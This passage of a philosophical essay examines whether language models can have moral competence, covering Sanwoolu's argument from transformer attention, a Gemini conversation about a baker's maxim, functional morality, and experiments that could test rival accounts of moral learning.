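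The paper argues that transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, can do the same job. Their attention mechanism weighs each word against the others in a passage, so a model can distinguish "lies" in "Speak no lies" from "lies" in "He lies down". Sanwoolu regards this as functionally equivalent to judgement, since both fit something general to a particular context.

This conclusion is premature, because sorting out the meanings of a word does not show that a system can pick out what matters morally, even if the same mechanism contributes to both. The paper's main illustration is a conversation with Google's Gemini about Harry, who bakes bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini first gave his maxim as using the oven even though it wastes energy, and rejected it because resources would run out if everyone did that. When Sanwoolu asked for other possible maxims, it offered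 three more. One was to use the oven because he could not afford a better one. Another, which Gemini rated as likely to pass, was to use it just this once while working towards a more sustainable solution.

Gemini's answers included relevant considerations, but the question didn't reveal Harry's maxim, the principle he is really acting on. Anyone who can choose among several descriptions of an act can usually find one that passes, which is also how people excuse themselves. Sanwoolu adds that the answers relied on consequences, whereas Kant would have looked for a contradiction in what Harry wills. Sanwoolu treats the answers as a simulation of sensitivity rather than moral deliberation, and the University of Kansas's account of the research, *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds* (Niccum, 2025), reports the same view.

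Sanwoolu compares a system without a childhood to a child who tells the truth because her parents do, before she understands why honesty matters. The comparison is fair, but it describes good moral performance rather than moral competence. Her parents expect her to understand later, and the proposal doesn't explain how a machine would come to understand.

Wallach and Allen had already named this middle ground, calling a machine functionally moral if it could assess and respond to some of the morally important features of its situation without being a full moral agent. Such a machine does more than a cash dispenser, whose designers have settled in advance everything it will do. The idea does not refute the argument from childhood, but it makes the conclusion less important, since for many purposes people may only need a system that reliably does the right thing.

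How much reliability we can expect depends on the task. Graff thinks rule-based systems might suit medical triage after a disaster, where many countries already use checklists and want decisions to be impersonal. They would be much less suited to judging whether a parent made an honest mistake in dealing with a tax office. Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of benefit fraud, and some politicians and journalists partly blamed officials' reliance on checklists and algorithms.

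### What each account of learning implies for machines

The accounts of how people acquire moral competence lead to different expectations about machines. The table states each expectation strongly enough that a result could count against it.

| Account | What it implies for machines | What would count against this |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Reading about other people's conflicts is not enough, and a machine needs conflicts of its own that defeat its way of thinking | A model trained only on text handles new kinds of moral problem as well as one that has also had such conflicts |
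| Testimony | Verdicts alone teach only verdicts, while reasons help a model that has the background to use them | A model trained on bare verdicts explains and extends them as well as one that also received reasons |
| Habituation | A machine must practise good conduct under guidance before it will act well under pressure | A model that has only read about good conduct resists temptation as well as one that has practised it |
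| Inborn moral grammar | A general learner with only a child's experience will miss some moral distinctions unless someone builds them in | A network with no built-in moral rules learns from such experience to tell means from side effects in new cases |
| Statistical inference | A machine can learn a community's rules from examples and from what nobody objects to, and will learn its mistakes too | Given ample and representative evidence, a model repeatedly learns rules that the evidence does not favour |

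Today's language models can't test whether moral grammar is inborn, because they have read far more than any child hears, including philosophers' articles about the trolley problem. A fair test is possible with less text. The BabyLM challenge, a competition to train language models on limited text, sets a maximum of 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by the age of thirteen. Researchers could remove explicit discussion of means and side effects from a collection of that size and see whether a model still learned to distinguish them. A failure would prove less than a success, because children also see what people do.

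There is already some evidence against the implication about habituation. Tice and colleagues trained models that made fewer harmful choices after only reading about well-behaved AI. But the models made these choices on multiple-choice questions, which involve little temptation, and nobody compared reading with an equal amount of practice.

Construction is the hardest to test because its defenders can describe any successful training as construction after the fact. They would have to say beforehand what kind of conflict they think a learner needs. Researchers could then train two copies of a model on equal amounts of material. One would read transcripts of disputes about sharing and promising. The other would take part in such disputes, with partners who could reject its proposals and whose cooperation it needed to reach its own goals. If the second copy did no better than the first on unfamiliar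 problems, it would be hard to maintain that taking part in the conflict matters.

The most interesting result would be a model that gave sound reasons for objecting to something everyone in its training text accepted. Researchers would have to check that it was not just overextending a rule from that text, as children sometimes do. Inference from other people's verdicts could not easily explain an objection that passed this check, and a constructionist would have good grounds for saying that the model had worked it out for itself.
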